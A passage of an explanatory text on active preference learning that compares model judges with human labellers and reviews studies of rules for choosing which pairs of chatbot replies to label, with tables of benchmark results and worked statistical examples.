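| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1% | 88.1% |

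Sending the judge uncertain pairs gave higher accuracy in less time than sending random ones, even though the uncertain pairs took longer to judge. On RewardBench, for instance, uncertainty-based selection scored 90.6% in 540 seconds with 24.1% of the pairs sent, while random selection scored 89.1% in 541 seconds with 42.5% sent.

The benefit was much smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a chatbot. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, the chatbot won 29.8% of comparisons when the system sent the judge the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, 28.5% when it sent a similar number at random, and 28.1% when it sent none. Sending 6.4% of pairs at random gave only 26.5%, worse than never using the judge. Differences of one or two points may therefore be mostly noise. Other models scored these answers, so the results don't measure what people would have preferred.

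The judge helped most where replies could be objectively right or wrong. On RM-Bench it scored 96% on mathematics and 88% on code, compared with 60% and 54% for the reward model alone. On chat the scores were 77% and 67%, and on safety the two scored almost the same. This is good evidence that a strong model can replace people when they would struggle to check a proof or a program. It is much weaker evidence that a model can replace a client choosing between two holidays they value almost equally, because reasoning cannot reveal a preference that the judge has no information about.

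A judge can look more reliable than people because it is more consistent. Suppose the judge always picks the longer reply, which is the better one in 60% of pairs, and people also choose correctly 60% of the time but make their mistakes independently. When a designer repeats the questions, the judge gives the same answer every time, while people give the same answer only 52% of the time. After thousands of answers, people's errors largely cancel out and the learner can find out what they value, but if it relies on the judge, it learns only that longer is better.

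The learner should also not treat the judge's verdicts as certain. Xu and colleagues give the winning reply a probability close to 1, or each reply ½ if the judge declares a tie. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the judge was right 79% of the time. If a preference learner took each verdict as 99% reliable, the verdicts would have to be right more than 85% of the time to do more good than harm on the logarithmic score used earlier, so at 79% they would do more harm. Treating them as 79% reliable would avoid this.

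To find out whether a judge answers the hard questions better than the client does, a designer needs reference answers that don't come from a model. The client could provide them by answering 100 of these questions without a time limit, with the facts in front of them and the options shown in both orders. The designer can then compare how often the judge and the client's usual quick answers match these considered answers. If the judge matches 75 and the quick answers match 60, the judge is probably the better source, although the difference of 15 has a margin of error of about 13. If even the client's considered answers change when the options swap places, there is no reliable reference, and the judge's consistency is no reason to trust it.

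## Testing the chosen questions against random ones

A system with a careful selection rule and a measured error curve may still learn no faster than one that asks questions at random. The designer can only find out by running both and comparing what they learn.

### A fair comparison

To test information gain on real clients, the designer of the computer assistant needs three versions that differ only in how they choose questions. The first picks them at random, the second ranks them by information gain under the plain logistic model, and the third ranks them by information gain under the measured error curve, minus a penalty for answering time. Without the third version, which allows for difficulty, the designer could not tell from a poor result for plain information gain whether to ask questions at random or to choose them using better estimates of how people err.

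All three versions should have the same budget, but the same number of answers can take different amounts of time. If chosen questions take 20 seconds each and random ones take 12, a client could answer 167 random questions in the 33 minutes needed for 100 chosen ones. The designer should therefore compare the versions after the same number of answers and again after the same number of minutes, including any time the client spends waiting. Trying a dozen settings of a selection rule and reporting only the best also favors the rule, because it gets twelve chances at a lucky result and the random draw, which has no settings, gets one.

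The designer should score the versions on questions drawn at random from the cases the assistant will face and set aside before the test begins. Scoring each learner on whatever remains in its pool would be unfair, because equally good learners could face tests of different difficulty. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions contains 200 near-ties, and after training, two learners both predict 90% of clear choices and 50% of near-ties correctly. If one learner spent its 150 questions on near-ties, only 50 near-ties remain among the other 850 questions, and it scores 88%. If the other asked 150 random questions, about 170 near-ties remain, and it scores 82%.

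Clients also make mistakes on the held-out questions, which makes the difference between learners look smaller. If clients answer 80% of these questions correctly, a learner that improves from 85% to 90% correct predictions will go from matching 71% of their answers to matching 74%. Letting clients take their time on these questions is therefore worthwhile.

The designer also wants to know whether a rule's questions make people less reliable. Each version should therefore repeat some of its own questions later, with the options swapped. The number of repeated questions needed in each group is about

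n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which people give the same answer twice. The factor 7.85 applies to a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and reports a difference that doesn't exist 5% of the time. For a fall in agreement from 75% to 65%, the designer needs about 330 repeated questions in each group. With only 50, the test would miss the fall about four times in five.

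If agreement falls from 75% to 65%, a question that splits the hypotheses evenly carries 0.23 bits of information instead of 0.40. This assumes that errors are independent, in which case 75% agreement corresponds to 85% correct answers and 65% to 77%. Detecting a smaller fall, from 75% to 70%, would take about 1,250 repeated questions in each group.

If 33 clients each repeat ten questions from every version, the designer gets 330 repeats per version. If the designer mixes the versions in random order, as Bıyık and colleagues did in their user study, a careless client lowers the agreement for all versions alike.

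Few designers can test every candidate rule on people, but simulation offers a cheaper first stage. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) simulate teachers with many kinds of irrationality to test learners that control simulated robots and similar systems. They score the learners on performance and on robustness to the teachers' irrationality, and they use this benchmark to examine design choices, including how a learner selects informative questions. The designer of the assistant could simulate clients with each of the four shapes of error described earlier. A rule that beats random questions only when errors follow the logistic curve probably isn't worth testing on people.

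Simulations can't reveal errors that nobody thought to program, so they are least reliable where people's answers are least understood. For moral judgements, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) argues that active learning often assumes conditions that may not hold, and that wrong predictions can seriously harm the people they affect. A designer studying moral judgements therefore has more reason to test the chosen questions against random ones rather than assume they will do better.

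### Nine ways to pick a pair of replies

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing which two chatbot replies to label for each prompt. The replies came from 30 language models of very different sizes, answering about 60,000 prompts. Another large language model, Qwen3-235B, rated both chosen replies from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the reply with the higher average counted as preferred. The active rules were guided by a learner made of 20 small networks, and the spread of the networks' predictions was used as the measure of its uncertainty.

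The rules differ in how they use that uncertainty. Suppose the learner estimates that the value gap between two replies is between −1.5 and 1.5 for one pair, and between 2.5 and 5.5 for another. The uncertainty about the gap is the same for both pairs, but under the logistic model, the chance that the first reply wins is between 18% and 82% for the first pair, and between 92% and 99.6% for the second.

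- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range of chances, so it takes the possible near-tie.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper end, so it takes the pair with the large gap.
- DRTS also looks for large gaps. It draws a random plausible value for every reply and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest.

The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labelled pairs and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They also used each set to fine-tune a chatbot by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. They tested the chatbot on mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and open-ended requests. The table shows the gains over the model they started from, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

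| Rule | Average score gap between the two replies | Gain of the fine-tuned chatbot | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, InfoMax was clearly worse than random pairs for fine-tuning the chatbot and no different for training the reward model. With the chatbot, InfoMax trailed random pairs on all four tests, and again, on average, with three other collections of prompts. With the reward model, it was slightly ahead on two of those collections and well behind on the third. Zhao and Jun's favourable results for near-ties came from reward models, so they don't conflict with the poor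 results for fine-tuning.

For fine-tuning, the two rules that look for large gaps did far better than random pairs. A chatbot trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs. The test of open-ended requests produced the largest gains, but the ranking is the same without it. The average gain on the other tests is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for InfoMax.

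DRTS and DeltaUCB's lead on the reward-model benchmark is less certain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average gains were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers chose each active rule's settings from twelve combinations, partly by their score on this same benchmark. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.025 for DRTS and 0.011 for DeltaUCB, so even if all twelve combinations were equally good, the best would score about 0.02 to 0.04 above the average by luck. Still, DeltaUCB beat random pairs on all four collections of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.061.

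The advantage for fine-tuning also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs gained 0.123 and 0.166, while DRTS gained 0.158 and 0.181. Large gaps helped much less than with DPO, at least once the chatbot had trained on the full set of pairs. InfoMax remained far behind under both methods. With IPO, its chatbot's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

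Large gaps succeed despite offering little information gain because the learner that picks the pairs isn't the model that trains on them. If the learner already knows which reply is better, it gains no information by asking. A chatbot can still learn from seeing a good reply next to a bad one, even if everybody knew beforehand which was which.

DeltaQwen is the clearest example because it uses no questions. It always pairs a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. It produced the best fine-tuned chatbot in the table but by far the worst reward model. A designer who only wants to improve a chatbot on common tasks with DPO may therefore do best to ask no questions. That doesn't help the computer assistant, which has to find out what one particular client wants.

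These results don't measure human error, because the judge scored each reply separately and always preferred the one with the higher score. By its own standard it never made a mistake, even when the scores were close. People probably answer the large-gap pairs more reliably than the pairs InfoMax picks. Human labels might therefore widen the difference for fine-tuning and turn the tie on the reward-model benchmark into a loss for InfoMax, but this experiment can't confirm either.

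### Choosing pairs while the chatbot learns

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active selection with picking pairs of replies at random, using chatbots that generate their own candidate replies during training. The active rule first selects the prompts to which the chatbot's replies are most unpredictable, then takes from these the pairs where the chatbot's own implied reward differs most between the replies. The study trained four small models, with at most seven billion parameters, and took labels from three reward models and several versions of GPT-5.

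The experiments measured how often a judge preferred the chatbot's replies after this training to its replies before. The active rule had a higher average than random selection in only 10 of the 27 comparisons. Random selection did better in all six comparisons where a GPT-5 model was the judge. For example, when GPT-5 itself both labelled the pairs and judged the replies, it preferred the trained chatbot's replies 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% of the time after training on chosen ones.

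With the active rule, one cycle of choosing pairs and training on them also took about 20 times as long, 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time is hard to justify when the labels come from a reward model, because those labels cost almost nothing. It would matter less if people supplied the labels, as long as nobody had to wait for the next question.

Oh and colleagues think the active rule may have one benefit, preventing collapses in which a chatbot loses much of its general ability. When they trained Gemma-2B, one of the weaker models, to be harmless, random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With chosen pairs, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

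But each average covers only three runs. An average loss of 9.6 points with the reported standard deviation of 15.9 would result if one run lost about 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. One collapse in three runs, compared with none in three, is weak evidence. On a different set of prompts, the active rule produced collapses as well. With one judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with chosen pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

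These collapses also show why a test should not rely on the judge that supplied the labels. In one run, Gemma-2B's replies got shorter until all 16 sampled replies were empty. The judge still preferred them to the original chatbot's replies more than 70% of the time.

The experiment provides little evidence about near-ties, because the rule chose pairs with a large difference. It also doesn't directly contradict Melikidze and colleagues, whose large-gap rules could choose among replies from 30 models. Oh and colleagues think random pairs did well because the chatbots already knew a great deal and their replies offered plenty to learn from. Another possibility is that replies from a single chatbot rarely differ enough in quality for a large-gap rule to find many pairs with large gaps. Melikidze and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they restricted DRTS to replies from the 15 largest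 models, the fine-tuned chatbot did much worse, but with the five largest and five smallest it did about as well as with all 30.

### Finding out why a rule failed

When chosen questions do worse than random ones, people may have answered them wrongly. The answers may also have been right but taught the learner little, or the questions may have been so similar that they covered too little of what the learner needed to learn. The designer needs to know which of these happened, because more careful answers would help only in the first case.

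| Check | Wrong answers | Right answers that teach little | Too little variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on repeated questions | Lower than for random questions | Can be just as high | Can be just as high |
| Training again on careful answers to the same questions | Helps clearly | Hardly helps | Hardly helps |
| Applying the same rule within each topic | Hardly helps | Hardly helps | Helps clearly |
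| Held-out score by topic | Lower on most topics | Lower on most topics | Lower mainly on topics the rule skipped |

The most useful check is to get better answers to the same questions. Suppose the assistant predicts 74% of held-out choices correctly after 300 random questions, but only 70% after 300 chosen ones. The designer then asks clients to answer all 600 again, without a time limit and with the options in both orders, and trains both versions on the new answers. If the scores rise to 76% for the random questions and 79% for the chosen ones, the chosen questions were good and the quick answers lowered their score. If the scores rise to 76% and 71%, the chosen questions are mainly at fault. In a simulation, the designer can run this check with little extra work by replacing the error-prone answerer with a perfect one.

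#### Wrong labels or hard lessons

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tried a less demanding version of this check. They split a collection of labelled pairs in half, trained a chatbot on one half with DPO, and measured how badly it predicted the labels in the other. They repeated this with new splits until they could rank every pair by its average loss. The loss is −ln of the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so it is 0.69 when the model scores both replies equally and 2.13 when it scores the rejected reply higher by 2. The pairs they call difficult are therefore mostly those where the model scores the two replies about equally or scores the rejected one higher, and people may find some of them easy.

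Training on only the easier half worked much better than training on everything. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, the win rate rose from 12.5% to 28.9% for one model and from 15.5% to 25.3% for another. Some of the gain came from longer answers, which the method tends to favour. Corrected for length, the win rates rose from 15.1% to 27.1% and from 18.2% to 24.9%.

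The researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs to test whether wrong labels were responsible. This didn't help, and they conclude that mislabelling isn't the main cause. But reversing the labels would only help if more than half of them were wrong. If people had labelled these pairs by tossing a coin, half of the labels would be wrong both before and after the reversal. People are likely to make random errors like these when two options are nearly tied, and the result doesn't rule them out.

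Two other findings support their conclusion better. They compared their method with one that uses a separate reward model to find and reverse labels that look wrong. This raised the two win rates only from 12.5% to 13.1% and from 15.5% to 15.9%. A reward model may miss many errors, however. They also found that larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. If the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, it isn't obvious why a larger model would benefit from more of them.

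A rule that selects pairs by uncertainty is likely to choose ones the model can't yet learn from, as happened with Karamcheti and colleagues' questions about photographs. So the designer may have to choose different questions as the model improves.

#### Ties with nothing to teach

A label can also be useless because the two options hardly differ. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with a chatbot that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per reply. When they trained it to prefer replies with three headings to replies with two, it began to use 81. When they reversed the preference, it used 1.1. When both replies had three headings, it used 6.1, and better labels could not have helped because the replies did not differ in the number of headings.

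They also give a mathematical argument, for a simple model that learns from two imperfect sources and always prefers the answers of the better one. They measure each source's quality, and the learner's, by how closely its weights point in the right direction, with 1 as perfect. The useful part of what the learner picks up is proportional to

(quality of the better source − quality of the worse source) × (1 − quality of the learner²)

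If the learner's quality is 0.8 and the sources' qualities are 0.5 and 0.3, this is 0.072. If the sources' qualities are 0.50 and 0.48, it is 0.0072. The learner also picks up some of the sources' mistakes, and this effect doesn't necessarily shrink as the gap between the sources does. So a learner can improve by comparing two sources that are both worse than itself, if one is clearly better than the other.

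On a larger scale, Geng and colleagues paired replies from seven models of different sizes in all 21 combinations and labelled the larger model's reply as better. The trained chatbot improved as the average difference in quality between the two models grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two combinations of strong models made the chatbot worse, even though the better model's replies were labelled as better, so a gap in quality isn't always enough to improve the chatbot.

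The 0.55 figure isn't comparable with the gaps in the earlier table. Geng and colleagues take the difference between two models' average scores, which would be zero for two equally good models. Melikidze and colleagues subtract the loser's score from the winner's in every pair and then average the differences. That average is positive even when the replies come from equally good models.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel their best set of pairs. It disagreed with the original label about one time in five, but training on the new labels gave almost the same average score, 62.9 instead of 63.4. Evidently, many doubtful labels did little harm to the chatbot's training when there was a clear average difference between the two models.

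The same explanation fits InfoMax. Its settings were identical for both uses, so the reward model and the chatbot presumably trained on the same labelled pairs. Those pairs trained a reward model about as well as random pairs did, so wrong labels probably did not cause the poor fine-tuning results. More likely, pairs of answers similar in quality gave the chatbot little to imitate or avoid.

#### Too much of the same

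DeltaQwen probably failed as a source for reward models because its pairs lacked diversity, which is also the explanation Melikidze and colleagues give. All of its replies came from the same two models, but a reward model has to judge replies from many others. Its labels should have been at least as clear as those for random pairs, because the gap between the two replies was larger.

In preference learning, the same thing could happen to an assistant that is more uncertain about flights than holidays and so asks only about flights. It might correctly predict 80% of a client's choices between flights but only 55% between holidays, whereas random questions would have given 74% for both. An average over all held-out questions would hide the cause, so the designer should report the score for each topic. Applying the rule separately within each topic then shows whether the lack of variety caused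 the problem.

Before accepting any of these explanations, the designer should check that the rule used a sensible estimate of the learner's uncertainty. Dropout failed to provide one in Shin and colleagues' experiments. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models and finds that a model's size and the model it starts from matter most. It suggests a check the designer can run on held-out pairs. The learner counts as confident about a pair if its confidence intervals for the two options' values don't overlap, and it should rarely be wrong about such pairs. If it is often wrong, the experiment has tested a bad estimate rather than the idea of asking informative questions.

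A designer can also keep asking some random questions after the test, perhaps one in five. These would cover topics that the rule rarely selects. Comparing repeat agreement on the random and chosen questions would also show whether the rule has started to select questions that people can't answer reliably. An assistant with a single client would have to pool its results with those of other assistants to make this comparison.
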